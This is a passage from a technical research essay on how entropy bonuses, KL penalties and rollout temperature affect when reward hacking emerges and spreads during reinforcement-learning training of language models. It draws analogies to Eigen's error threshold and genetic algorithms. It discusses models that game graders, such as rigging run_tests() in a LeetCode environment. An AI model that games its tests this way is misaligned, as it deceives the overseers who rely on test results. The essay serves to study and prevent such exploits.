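The policy is $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely to produce the exploit as any single competitor, and there are $M-1$ competitors. These two numbers are equal near $\lambda = 1/\ln M$, where the exploit gets half of the rollouts.

| λ | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 | M = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 0.07 | 99.9% | 62% | 0.16% |
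| 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |
| Critical λ | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.048 |

With a million texts, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the exploit's share from nearly all rollouts to about one in 46. The share always changes smoothly, as it does with two strategies, but the change becomes steeper relative to $\lambda$ as $M$ grows. With a million texts, the share falls from 90% to 10% as $\lambda$ rises from 0.062 to 0.086.

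Physicists see the same pattern when a material loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Krug notes in *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* that Eigen's threshold is mathematically equivalent to this kind of transition in the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. In the formula for the exploit, $\lambda$ corresponds to temperature. When $\lambda$ exceeds its critical value, the number of alternatives outweighs the reward.

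Like Eigen's critical error rate, the critical $\lambda$ is inversely proportional to length. If a response has $L$ tokens and two plausible choices at each, there are $2^L$ possible texts, and the critical $\lambda$ is $1/(L \ln 2)$. For 300 tokens this is 0.0048.

That calculation assumes a bonus on the entropy of the whole response. The usual token-level bonus leaves out the entropy of later tokens, and its threshold is very different. Suppose that only one of the two choices at every position keeps the exploit alive, and let $V$ be the chance that the rest of the response completes it. Choosing the right token is then worth $V$ and choosing the wrong one is worth nothing. The resting probability of the right token is

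$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V/\lambda}}.$$

At the last token, $V = 1$. Each token back multiplies $V$ by $p$, so after 300 tokens $V = p^{300}$, the chance of writing the whole exploit.

| λ | Exploit's share, bonus on tokens | Exploit's share, bonus on whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 0.1 | 99% | nearly 0 |
| 0.12 | 90% | nearly 0 |
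| 0.13 | 65% | nearly 0 |
| 0.14 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The token-level bonus has a critical $\lambda$ of about 0.13, almost 30 times the critical $\lambda$ for a bonus on whole responses. The difference arises because a bonus on whole responses gives the policy credit for the variety of the vast number of texts that can follow a wrong token, and the token-level bonus does not.

The drop between 0.13 and 0.14 is abrupt because mistakes compound. When later tokens are unreliable, the right choice at an early token brings less expected reward. The bonus then makes the early token more random, which lowers the value of the right choices at the tokens before it. At $\lambda = 0.13$ the last token is wrong about 0.05% of the time and the first token about 0.7%. Length also matters less, since a response of 3,000 tokens lowers the token-level threshold only to about 0.1.

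These values assume a raw reward gap of 1. Under GRPO the effective gap is roughly 2 to 4, which raises the critical $\lambda$ by about the same factor. The values also assume that every token of the exploit must be exact, which is true of few exploits. The number of competing texts is hard to estimate for a real model.

A penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model requires no such count. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the exploit's log-odds settle at $z_{\text{ref}} + D/\beta$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds in the reference copy and $D$ is the reward gap. The exploit therefore appears in half of the rollouts when $\beta = D/|z_{\text{ref}}|$. For a base rate of 0.09%, as in the LeetCode environment, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is about −7, so with $D = 1$ the critical $\beta$ is 0.14. The exploit would settle at 95% for $\beta = 0.1$ and at 12% for $\beta = 0.2$. The base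 rate takes the place of $1/M$ in the entropy bonus formula, and developers can measure it if the exploit isn't too rare. The formula treats the penalty as acting on whole strategies, so a token-by-token penalty could again behave differently.

### Strategies with many forms

So far the exploit has been a single text. A strategy's multiplicity is the number of distinct token sequences that carry it out. If $W_E$ texts carry out the exploit and $W_H$ texts carry out the honest solution, and each text within a strategy earns the same reward, then adding up their shares gives resting log-odds of

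$$\ln\frac{x_E}{x_H} = \frac{D}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{W_E}{W_H}.$$

This follows from the same derivation and applies to a bonus on the entropy of whole responses. The second term is the difference in entropy between the two strategies when all their texts are equally likely.

A narrow exploit can therefore become rarer than a broad honest strategy that earns less. Suppose the exploit earns 1 and has a single form, while the honest solution earns 0.8 on average and has 10,000 forms. The exploit's share is 99.998% at $\lambda = 0.01$, 69% at 0.02, 7% at 0.03 and 0.5% at 0.05. The two strategies are equally common at $\lambda = 0.2/\ln 10{,}000$, or about 0.022.

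Multiplicity can also favor the exploit. In the LeetCode environment, a rigged `run_tests()` passes any code, so the rest of the answer can be almost anything that runs, whereas a correct solution has to solve the problem. The hack therefore probably has far more forms than the honest answer. If so, a bonus on whole-response entropy would push the model toward hacking even when both earn full reward.

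Biologists have found a similar effect of mutation. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations of computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each pair came from its own ancestor, and one population in each pair had a mutation rate four times as high as the other's. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

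They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough. Most of the faster program's advantage depended on accurate copying, and mutations did less harm to the slower one. Wilke and colleagues call this survival of the flattest, because the winners were in lower but flatter regions of the fitness landscape, the map from each sequence to its fitness.

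In an invented example of this switch, type A makes 2 copies per round, and any error in its 300 letters ruins a copy. Type B makes only 1.5 copies, but just 100 of its letters matter. Their replacement rates, $2(1-u)^{300}$ and $1.5(1-u)^{100}$, are equal at a per-letter error rate of $u = 0.14\%$. Above that rate, type A loses to type B, whereas it would lose to an unselected background with a fitness of 1 only above 0.23%.

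The same arithmetic applies to a single batch of rollouts. If a hack has 30 tokens that must be right and an honest solution has 300, a mistake rate of 0.3% per token ruins 9% of the hacks and 59% of the honest solutions. Even if both strategies pass the tests whenever the model writes them correctly, the hack earns more reward on average. Making the model more random can create a reward gap in favor of hacking, provided that random errors are less likely to break the hack than the honest solution.

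However, a strategy's robustness to mutation is different from the number of texts that carry it out. A strategy is robust if small changes to its texts usually produce other texts that carry out the same strategy. Bull and colleagues call the set of genotypes that produce one trait its neutral network, and show that an inferior type competes better when its network is larger and its members can mutate into each other. Ten thousand texts would give a strategy little protection against mutation if small changes to any of them produced failures. The formula with $W_E$ and $W_H$ depends only on the number of texts, so it gives them the same weight as ten thousand texts that differ by one harmless word.

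Harmless changes also raise Eigen's threshold. If a fraction $f$ of errors leave the master's function intact, the critical error rate is approximately

$$u = \frac{\ln s}{L(1-f)}.$$

With $s = 2$ and 300 letters, the highest error rate per letter that selection can tolerate rises from 0.23% to 0.46% when half of all errors are harmless. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* concludes that harmless errors increase the length selection can maintain by only a limited amount for plausible values of $f$, the fraction of errors that are harmless, and that the gain becomes infinite only when every error is harmless. Many changes to code are harmless, such as renaming variables or rewording comments, so the part of a 300-token exploit that must be exact may be much shorter.

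Neural networks can evolve robustness to mutation too. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a simulation in which lethal mutations became less frequent over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more frequent. These networks copied themselves with mutations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network by gradients. The result is therefore evidence that survival of the flattest can occur in neural networks under mutation, but little evidence about gradient training.

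### Thresholds in genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms are a closer precedent in computing. They search for good solutions by keeping a population of candidates, copying the better ones, mutating them and recombining pairs. The user has to choose a mutation rate high enough to find new solutions but low enough to keep the good ones.

Cerf, in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, proves that the outcome depends on

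$$\pi = \sigma(1-p_C)(1-p_M)^{\ell}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a candidate in bits, $p_M$ the chance of mutating each bit, and $p_C$ the chance of recombining a pair. The quantity $\sigma$ measures how strongly selection favors the best candidate. If the algorithm picks each parent as the best of $t$ randomly drawn candidates, $\sigma$ equals $t$. Cerf interprets $\pi$ as roughly the average number of intact offspring that the best candidate produces.

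When $\pi$ is below 1, the population can lose its best candidate quickly. Cerf proves that in this case, a single perfect candidate of fitness 2 among others of fitness 1 disappears within a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. When $\pi$ is above 1, an advantageous mutant has a fixed chance of spreading to a substantial part of the population, regardless of population size.

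With 300 bits, $\sigma = 2$ and no recombination, the critical mutation rate is 0.23%, as in Eigen's model. Recombining 30% of pairs lowers it to 0.11%. Cerf recommends choosing settings that put $\pi$ only slightly above 1, because less mutation would slow the search. He also warns that his results describe large populations and long candidates, and that it is very hard to judge how relevant they are to a practical problem. He credits a thesis by Gabriela Ochoa with demonstrating error thresholds in these algorithms over a wide range of problems.

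Users of genetic algorithms normally want to keep the fittest candidate, whereas a developer worried about reward hacking wants to lose the exploit and keep the honest solutions. But a solution's error threshold depends on its reward and robustness, not on what the developer wants. If the honest solution is long and exact and the hack is short, increasing randomness eliminates the honest solution first. It eliminates the hack first only if the hack is more fragile or has little advantage in reward.

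### Limits of the analogy

The sharp threshold in Eigen's model depends on a fitness landscape in which one sequence is fitter than the others, which are all equally fit. Garske's *Error thresholds in a mutation–selection model with Hopfield-type fitness* studies landscapes where fitness depends on a sequence's distance from several reference patterns, and finds thresholds for only some parameter values. Rewards in language-model training also differ from Eigen's landscape. The LeetCode grader gives partial credit for code that compiles, so a model that becomes too random to write a working exploit can still settle on writing code that compiles.

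Researchers disagree about what counts as an error threshold. Tejero and colleagues list four kinds from earlier work, including the loss of the fittest sequence, a sharp change in average fitness, and the point beyond which more mutation no longer changes fitness. All four occur at the same mutation rate on Eigen's landscape but can occur at different rates on others. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls the threshold's position a matter of definition when mutations can recreate the master, and places it where the master type makes up half the population. The critical $\lambda$ for the exploit follows the same convention. Keeping hacking below 1% would require a higher value, about 0.11 rather than 0.072 for a million texts.

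Population size affects the error threshold in biology for reasons that apply only partly to reinforcement learning. Bull and colleagues explain that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one when population size times mutation rate is far above 1, although the threshold is less sharp. In a small population, chance can eliminate the fittest type even below the threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports that the mutation rate at which populations move from a high fitness peak to a flatter one also depends on population size.

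Using fewer rollouts per batch makes training noisier, but it doesn't remove rare strategies the way a small population loses rare types. When a type dies out in a population of 256 molecules, it is gone unless a mutation recreates it. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent from most batches of 256 rollouts, but the model can still produce it in the next batch because its parameters keep the policy's probabilities between batches.

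Eigen's error rate is also fixed, whereas a model can learn to cancel the effect of a high rollout temperature if the loss uses the tempered probabilities. If the error rate at $T = 1.5$ is 1% per token, only 5% of attempts at an exact 300-token sequence succeed, but training can bring the error rate back down. Unless an entropy bonus or something else opposes this, rollout temperature sets no permanent threshold. It can still keep an exploit from taking over if successes are too rare for the model to learn from them before the run ends.

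In Eigen's model, mutants close to the master stay common below the threshold because the master keeps producing them. At the resting point with a bonus on whole responses, however, all texts with the same reward are equally common, whether or not they resemble the exploit. The formula $e^{r_i/\lambda}$ has the form of Bayes' theorem, which reweights prior probabilities by evidence. Selection without mutation has that form too, but Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the correspondence fails once mutation is added. Eigen's threshold and the critical $\lambda$ therefore come from different equations, although they depend on length in a similar way.

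The derivation of the critical $\lambda$ also treats every text as a separate option with its own adjustable probability. In a language model, the probabilities of related texts rise together, much as hacking spills over from one prompt to another in SimHack. Counting $M$ independent competitors can therefore greatly overstate the competition an exploit faces.

How much this matters probably depends on the exploit. If the model learns a general habit, such as writing tests that always pass, then only a few habits compete and the exploit's share changes gradually with $\lambda$. If the exploit is an exact string that works for only one problem, the model has to raise that string above all the alternatives, and the calculation with $M$ texts describes the competition better. Shared structure can also change the landscape. In *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest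 Tragedy*, simulated populations moved to a lower but wider peak when mutations were frequent and large. Some of the simulated organisms also inherited a matrix that controls how their genes combine into traits, and according to the title, reducing the interactions between genes can avoid the move.

Both thresholds describe where a population or policy settles after a long time, but a training run may stop much earlier. With natural gradients and $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, where $\eta$ is the step size, the influence of the starting point takes 1,000 steps to fade by a factor of $e$, which is five times the length of the LeetCode runs. An exploit that is common at the start of a run that short could still be common at the end, even if $\lambda$ is above the critical value.

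## Faster discovery against weaker selection

A training run may end long before the mix of strategies settles, so the speed of an exploit's takeover matters as well as its end point. An entropy bonus makes a rare exploit grow faster, and it leaves more honest rollouts once the exploit is common. The two-strategy equation derived earlier, $dz/dt = D - \lambda z$, gives the size of each effect.

Suppose an exploit has a base rate of 0.01% and earns 0.5 more reward than the honest strategy. Its log-odds start at −9.21, and it makes up half of the rollouts when they reach zero. Solving the equation for that moment gives

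$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{9.21\,\lambda}{D}\right).$$

| λ | Time to a 50% share | Final share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13.1 | 99.995% |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 73% |

One unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. A bonus of $\lambda = 0.01$ shortens the exploit's takeover by only 8% and offers little protection afterward. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the takeover is 29% shorter, and honest rollouts still eventually fall to about 1 in 22,000, so a small bonus speeds up the exploit and offers almost no protection. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the takeover is four times as fast, but 27% of rollouts stay honest. Protection requires a $\lambda$ of about the same size as the reward gap.

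These times assume natural gradients. Under ordinary gradients, which move rare strategies much more slowly, the same exploit takes about 10,000 units without a bonus and about 1,100 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The final shares are the same, but the speedup is larger, about ninefold. In both cases the equation leaves out the time before the exploit is first sampled.

### Broad and narrow exploits

The table assumes that both strategies have the same number of phrasings. Under a bonus on the entropy of whole responses, a strategy with more phrasings gains an advantage, and the equation becomes

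$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \lambda\left(z - \ln\frac{W_E}{W_H}\right),$$

where $W_E$ and $W_H$ count the texts that carry out the exploit and the honest strategy. Suppose the honest strategy has $e^{20}$ times as many phrasings, or about 485 million. That is less extreme than it sounds, because 29 free two-way choices of wording are enough to produce it.

| λ | Time to a 50% share | Final share of the exploit |
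|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 26.8 | nearly 100% |
| 0.02 | 52 | 99.3% |
| 0.025 | never passes 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | never passes 50% | 0.005% |

Setting $\lambda = 0.05$ shortened the takeover by 29% in the first example, but here it pushes the exploit below its base rate. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the exploit would still eventually dominate, but it would take almost three times as long as without a bonus, and many runs would stop before then.

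For small $\lambda$, the bonus leaves the takeover time unchanged when the honest strategy has about 100 times as many phrasings as the exploit. This ratio is the square root of the starting odds against the exploit, which are about 10,000 to 1. If the ratio of phrasings is lower, the bonus speeds up the takeover, because its help while the exploit is very rare outweighs its later hindrance. If the ratio is higher, the bonus slows the takeover.

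An entropy bonus can therefore speed up broad exploits, which probably include a rigged `run_tests()`, and slow down narrow ones, such as an exploit that needs one exact string. The usual token-level bonus doesn't count the variety of later text, so it slows narrow exploits much less. The speedup from the first table is therefore the more likely result in ordinary training code.

Viruses face a similar trade-off, because they must mutate to escape an immune response but many mutations are harmful. In a simple model, a genome picks up $U$ mutations per copy on average, and the chance that a copy carries a useful mutation and no harmful one is proportional to $Ue^{-U}$. That chance peaks at one mutation per copy, much as the chance of sampling a working exploit peaks at a moderate temperature. In experiments with poliovirus, a strain that copies its genome more accurately than usual does worse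 in mice, and drugs that raise the error rate also weaken the virus.

### Training at different temperatures

Developers tune rollout temperature mostly for benchmark scores, but their results also show how a model responds to it. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Nvidia model on math problems at three temperatures. They recorded token-level entropy after applying the temperature and tested every finished model at a temperature of 0.6. The scores are percentages on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

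| Training temperature | Entropy, start to end | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 |

The middle temperature did best, and Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a temperature that keeps this entropy near 0.3. The middle temperature beat 1.0 by only 0.1 points on AIME 2025. They report one result per temperature, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of that lead.

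The entropy column matters more for exploits than the scores. The hottest run started with the most entropy and ended with much less than the middle run. Liu and colleagues suspect that sampling at 1.0 produced more wrong answers, since early rewards were 3% to 4% lower than at 0.85, and that training then favored safer choices. This fits the earlier prediction that a model can learn to cancel the effect of a high temperature, but cancellation doesn't explain why entropy rose at 0.85. If rollout temperature acts like a mutation rate, it sets the rate only at the start of a run, and a hotter setting can lead to a lower rate a few hundred steps later.

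Training can also fail when the temperature is too high. In a sweep with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhuang and colleagues got satisfactory training only at temperatures below 1.4. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral chose 1.0 for its 24-billion-parameter reasoning model because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave incoherent text. An exploit that needs a temperature of 1.5 to appear regularly may therefore appear only in runs that also fail to learn the task.

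### Temperature with a reward that pays for confidence

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of temperature against a flawed reward in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, rewarding it for certainty about its own output without running any tests on its code. They tried four measures of certainty, including low token-level entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens.

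A model can raise this kind of reward without solving anything. By step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a model trained with real tests still wrote about 5,300. Accuracy rose for the first few dozen steps and then fell. The table gives the highest and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, but omits the default temperature of 1.0 because those runs lasted longer.

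| What the reward measured | T = 0.8, peak and end | T = 1.2, peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.1%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 11.0% |
| Low token-level entropy | 15.9%, 12.8% | 15.2%, 11.7% |
| High probability of the written text | 15.2%, 12.9% | 15.6%, 12.1% |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 15.6%, 13.4% | 15.6%, 11.8% |

Every run degenerated, and the higher-temperature run ended lower for all four rewards. Jin and colleagues recommend high temperatures for anyone using such rewards early in training, but that run peaked higher for only two of the four.

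Several other settings had the effects expected from selection. With the first reward in the table, certainty rose faster with 16 rollouts per prompt than with 8 or 12, and the collapse came earlier with three passes over each batch than with one. Penalizing departure from the starting model slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

This experiment tests only the selection half of the trade-off. In almost every group of rollouts, some answers are slightly shorter and more confident than others, so training never had to wait for a rare discovery. More randomness could have helped only by weakening selection, and it gave no lasting protection. Unusually, the reward also directly favors low randomness, which adds pressure on the model to cancel the effect of temperature. An exploit such as a rigged `run_tests()` adds no such pressure.

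### Why the same bonus can fail in opposite ways

Entropy bonuses are hard to set because their effect depends on how the reward is changing the policy at the same time. Rastogi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with the same bonus coefficient on two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only math problems, but rose out of control when it was a mixture of math and code. They dropped the bonus and reported it among the methods that hadn't worked.

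The two-strategy equation offers a possible explanation, though nobody has tested it on these runs. The resting point depends on $D/\lambda$, so a single coefficient can be too weak where the reward strongly favors one choice and too strong where it barely distinguishes between choices. Code may contain more tokens where the choice barely affects the reward, such as variable names and comments. If so, a developer who tunes a coefficient on one set of tasks learns little about how it will affect an exploit in another.

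Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain that when every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the GRPO advantage is zero and only the entropy bonus still updates the model on that prompt. This happens more often as the model solves more problems, and the bonus then makes the model less certain about answers that already work. In their experiments, the bonus kept entropy high but gave worse results than plain GRPO.

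The same thing should happen to a successful exploit. Once every response to a prompt uses the exploit and passes, reward no longer reinforces it on that prompt, and the entropy bonus pushes the model toward alternatives. Some of those alternatives fail, which restores the exploit's advantage, so training will probably settle at a balance with some exploitation and some failure.

Mistral's replacement for the bonus acts on selection instead. Rastogi and colleagues loosened only the upper limit in GRPO's clipping, to between 26% and 30%, which lets rare tokens gain more probability. Entropy then held up on math and fell gradually on the mixture. However, the looser limit also lets the tokens of an exploit gain more probability, so it could speed up a takeover without increasing the number of sampled exploits. Rastogi and colleagues also noticed that telling the model to be as casual and as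 long as it wanted raised its entropy.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trace runaway entropy to the average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. When they trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with the looser upper limit, entropy jumped between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable while scores stopped improving. Most of the growth came from responses with a negative advantage. Such responses usually have a fairly high probability under the model, and lowering it spreads the difference over many other texts without favoring a better one.

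Their fix replaces the average with a quantile, a cutoff in the sorted rewards of the group. With their default setting and pass-or-fail rewards, the rule works as follows:

- If at most 60% of the responses pass, passing responses get a positive advantage and failures get zero.
- If more than 60% pass, failures get a negative advantage and passing responses get zero.

About 80% of responses then contribute nothing to the update. On AIME 2024, the share of correct answers rose from 39.7% to 48.2%. Across four training methods and three benchmarks, accuracy improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. Wu and colleagues set the cutoff based on entropy, using a higher quantile when entropy is too low and a lower one when entropy is too high.

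The new rule would change how a hack spreads, although the experiments contained no known loophole. In a group of 16 attempts with one hack and 15 failures, the hack's advantage would be 4.0 instead of 3.75, so a newly discovered hack would be reinforced slightly more. Once ten of the 16 pass, the rule stops rewarding hacks directly. Hacks could still become more common then, because the update keeps penalizing failures and hacks may fail less often than honest attempts.

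### Temperatures that change during training

A fixed temperature has to work for both discovery and learning, and several methods vary it instead. They differ in when they add randomness, which should also affect when exploits appear.

Liao and colleagues adjust the temperature after every training step to keep entropy at its starting level. If $H_0$ is the entropy of the first batch, $H_t$ the current entropy and $V$ the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, the new temperature is

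$$T_{t+1} = T_t\left(1 + \frac{T_t \ln(H_0/H_t)}{\ln V + \ln \ln V}\right).$$

For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, halving the entropy raises the next temperature by about 5%. During the last 40% of training, the target drops slowly to 90% of the starting entropy. Final targets of 80% and 85% made training unstable. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of correct answers on AIME 2024 from 37.5% to 42.8%, averaged over three runs. The average gain over four benchmarks was smaller, from 60.4% to 62.0%. The method also gives more rollouts to harder problems, so the gain can't be attributed to the temperature schedule alone.

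The schedule works like raising the mutation rate whenever selection narrows the population. As a model grows confident in honest solutions, the sampling temperature rises and makes an undiscovered exploit more likely to appear. After an exploit has taken over, the higher temperature would keep producing rollouts that depart from it. Which effect matters more depends on whether the exploit has appeared by the time entropy falls.

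Yang and colleagues compared the schedule in *Let It Calm*, which lowers the temperature over the course of each response, with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Models trained with the schedule solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts. Their entropy recovered in the middle of training, whereas it fell steadily at fixed temperatures. The schedule's advantage was smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt than with fewer. This is what we would expect if training were limited by the supply of rare successes, because more rollouts and higher temperatures are two ways of finding the same ones.

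The formula lowers the temperature from 1.2 to 1.0 over about the first 5 tokens of a response at the start of training, and over about the first 190 after 200 training steps. An exploit that begins in the middle of a response would come after the heated tokens early in a run, but could fall among them later.

Zhuang and colleagues' method, which raises the temperature only for uncertain tokens, increased average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.0% at a fixed temperature of 1.0 to 23.5%. On AIME 2025, however, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 51.7% to 40.5%. More randomness during training therefore left the trained model with less variety, at least on that benchmark.

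They also propose sampling the rollouts for each prompt at different temperatures. If an exploit depends on one choice that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1.0, spreading the rollouts evenly over 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 would make the exploit about six times as common as sampling them all at 1.0. The cooler rollouts would still supply coherent answers, so a mixture might find exploits quickly without the loss of quality that a single high temperature causes.

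Scores on math problems can't show how any of these schedules, or the learned temperature that Dang's team uses, would affect hacking.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied rollout temperature or the entropy coefficient in an environment with a known loophole and measured when hacking began. Experiments on the supply of exploits changed their base rate or the number of rollouts, and experiments on temperature measured accuracy. Models are therefore the basis for the mutation comparison's central prediction, that more randomness brings an exploit forward when it is rare and holds it back when it is common.

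The LeetCode environment would be a good place to test it, because its exploit starts at a known rate of 0.09% and takes hold after 80 to 100 steps. The designers of a test could train at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, with top-p switched off so that it can't discard rare tokens. If the exploit depended on a single unlikely token, its rate would change as follows:

| Rollout temperature | Predicted exploit rate | Expected attempts per step of 256 rollouts |
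|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0045% | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.09% | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 0.29% | 0.74 |

If the exploit instead depended on about ten 50/50 choices, temperature would hardly change its rate. Deng and colleagues saw hacking emerge at a temperature of 0.7, which suggests that the table overstates the effect of temperature. Researchers could settle this before training by sampling the untrained model at each temperature and counting exploit attempts. About 110,000 responses at a temperature of 1.0 would contain roughly 100 attempts, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

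The experiment also needs two versions of the loss, one computed with the tempered probabilities and one computed at a temperature of 1 with importance weights. If raising the sampling temperature made hacking appear earlier only with the first version, that would support the idea that extra samples act like mutations only when training makes the policy more likely to repeat them.

Raising the sampling temperature usually makes correct solutions rarer, which increases a hack's advantage. If hacking starts earlier at a high temperature, the cause could therefore be stronger selection rather than more discoveries. Experiments could help separate these explanations by recording the honest pass rate, the step of the first rewarded hack, and the step at which half of the rollouts contain a hack.

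Small entropy bonus coefficients are unlikely to have a detectable effect. A lone hack in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75. With a reward gap of that size, a coefficient of 0.01 speeds up the exploit's initial growth by about 2%, and a coefficient of 0.1 by about 19%. Chance alone shifted the median onset by 23.5% in the runs by Deng and colleagues, so a test of the bonus would need coefficients above 0.1 or many more than five runs per setting.

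Every trained model should answer the test problems at the same temperature, because a model trained at a high temperature hacks more often when it samples at a lower one. A second environment with a narrow exploit, such as a hidden reward for one exact sentence, would test whether an entropy bonus slows narrow exploits and speeds up broad ones. Prime Intellect's forest stories would be an easy starting point.

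### Hot sampling before training

If a higher sampling temperature makes rare exploits more common, developers could use it to look for them before training begins. They would sample the starting model at that temperature on the training prompts, grade the responses, and read the ones that pass or that tamper with the grader. They could then repair the reward before any update reinforces the exploit. This proposal is an inference from the sampling formulas, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

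At a temperature of 1.5, an exploit that depends on a single 1-in-10,000 choice becomes about 21 times as common, but most attempts would contain mistakes that break the code, so the grader would reject them. A person or another model reading the responses could still recognize a broken attempt to rewrite the tests. Reading responses for attempted exploits therefore works at higher temperatures than searching for high rewards.

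Raising the temperature only at the beginning of each response might work better. This would make early departures from the usual strategy more common and leave the rest of the text coherent. Estimating how often the exploit occurs at normal temperatures would also be easier, because each heated token needs an importance weight, which adds variance. If each heated token inflates the variance by 1%, heating 20 tokens inflates it by only 22%. Several searches, each heating a different part of the response, would cover exploits that begin later.

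Sampling at a high temperature would miss some loopholes. If an exploit requires many choices between about equally likely options, raising the temperature doesn't make it more common, so finding it takes more samples. The starting model may also lack an exploit that it learns later. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the model could explain how to exploit its tests only after about 100 training steps. Repeating the search on copies of the model saved during training would find some of these later exploits.

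The search would also give little evidence of which loophole would take over first, because sampling at a high temperature favors exploits that depend on a single unlikely token, while training reinforces those that earn reward often. After finding the loopholes, developers could estimate how many rewards each one would earn per step by sampling at the temperature planned for training.

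## Entropy collapse once one strategy dominates

A model can find loopholes by sampling only while its responses still vary, and reinforcement learning reduces that variety. Entropy collapse is a large, lasting fall in policy entropy during training, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes it as frequent when rewards can be checked automatically. For reward hacking, collapse matters most after an exploit dominates the model's responses. If the model produces only the exploit, training has nothing else to reinforce, even after the developer fixes the reward.

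### How reinforcing a winner removes the alternatives

Entropy collapse is a feedback loop, as Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Each update raises the probability of responses that scored above their group's average. Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses become less likely and the next batch contains fewer of them. That batch therefore yields fewer new successes, and training reinforces a narrower set of behaviors.

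Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the size of this effect, building on a derivation by Jiacai Liu. Under natural gradients, one update changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\,A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, and the covariance runs over the actions that the policy samples. If likely actions tend to earn more than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the reward goes mainly to unlikely actions, entropy rises. Ordinary gradients give the same formula with $\pi(a)A(a)$ in place of $A(a)$.

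For a single token with probability $p$, the formula implies that raising its logit lowers the entropy when $p$ is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it when $p$ is below. At an entropy of 0.3 nats the dividing line is 74%, and most sampled tokens are well above it, so reinforcing a successful response makes the model more certain about most of the response's tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the most likely token in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

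A failed response has the opposite effect, because lowering the logit of a likely token spreads probability over the other tokens. Cui's team found that the two effects don't cancel, as they roughly would if success were unrelated to how likely a response was. In their training of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its changes closely followed those in entropy. It was largest on the problems the model already solved most often.

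The loop eventually stalls because a collapsed model is hard to change in any direction. If 99% of rollouts use an exploit, about 85% of groups of 16 contain nothing else, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 16 earn the same reward. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result consistent with this, which is that without some control on entropy, the policy's entropy limits the size of the final gradient.

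### The entropy hump

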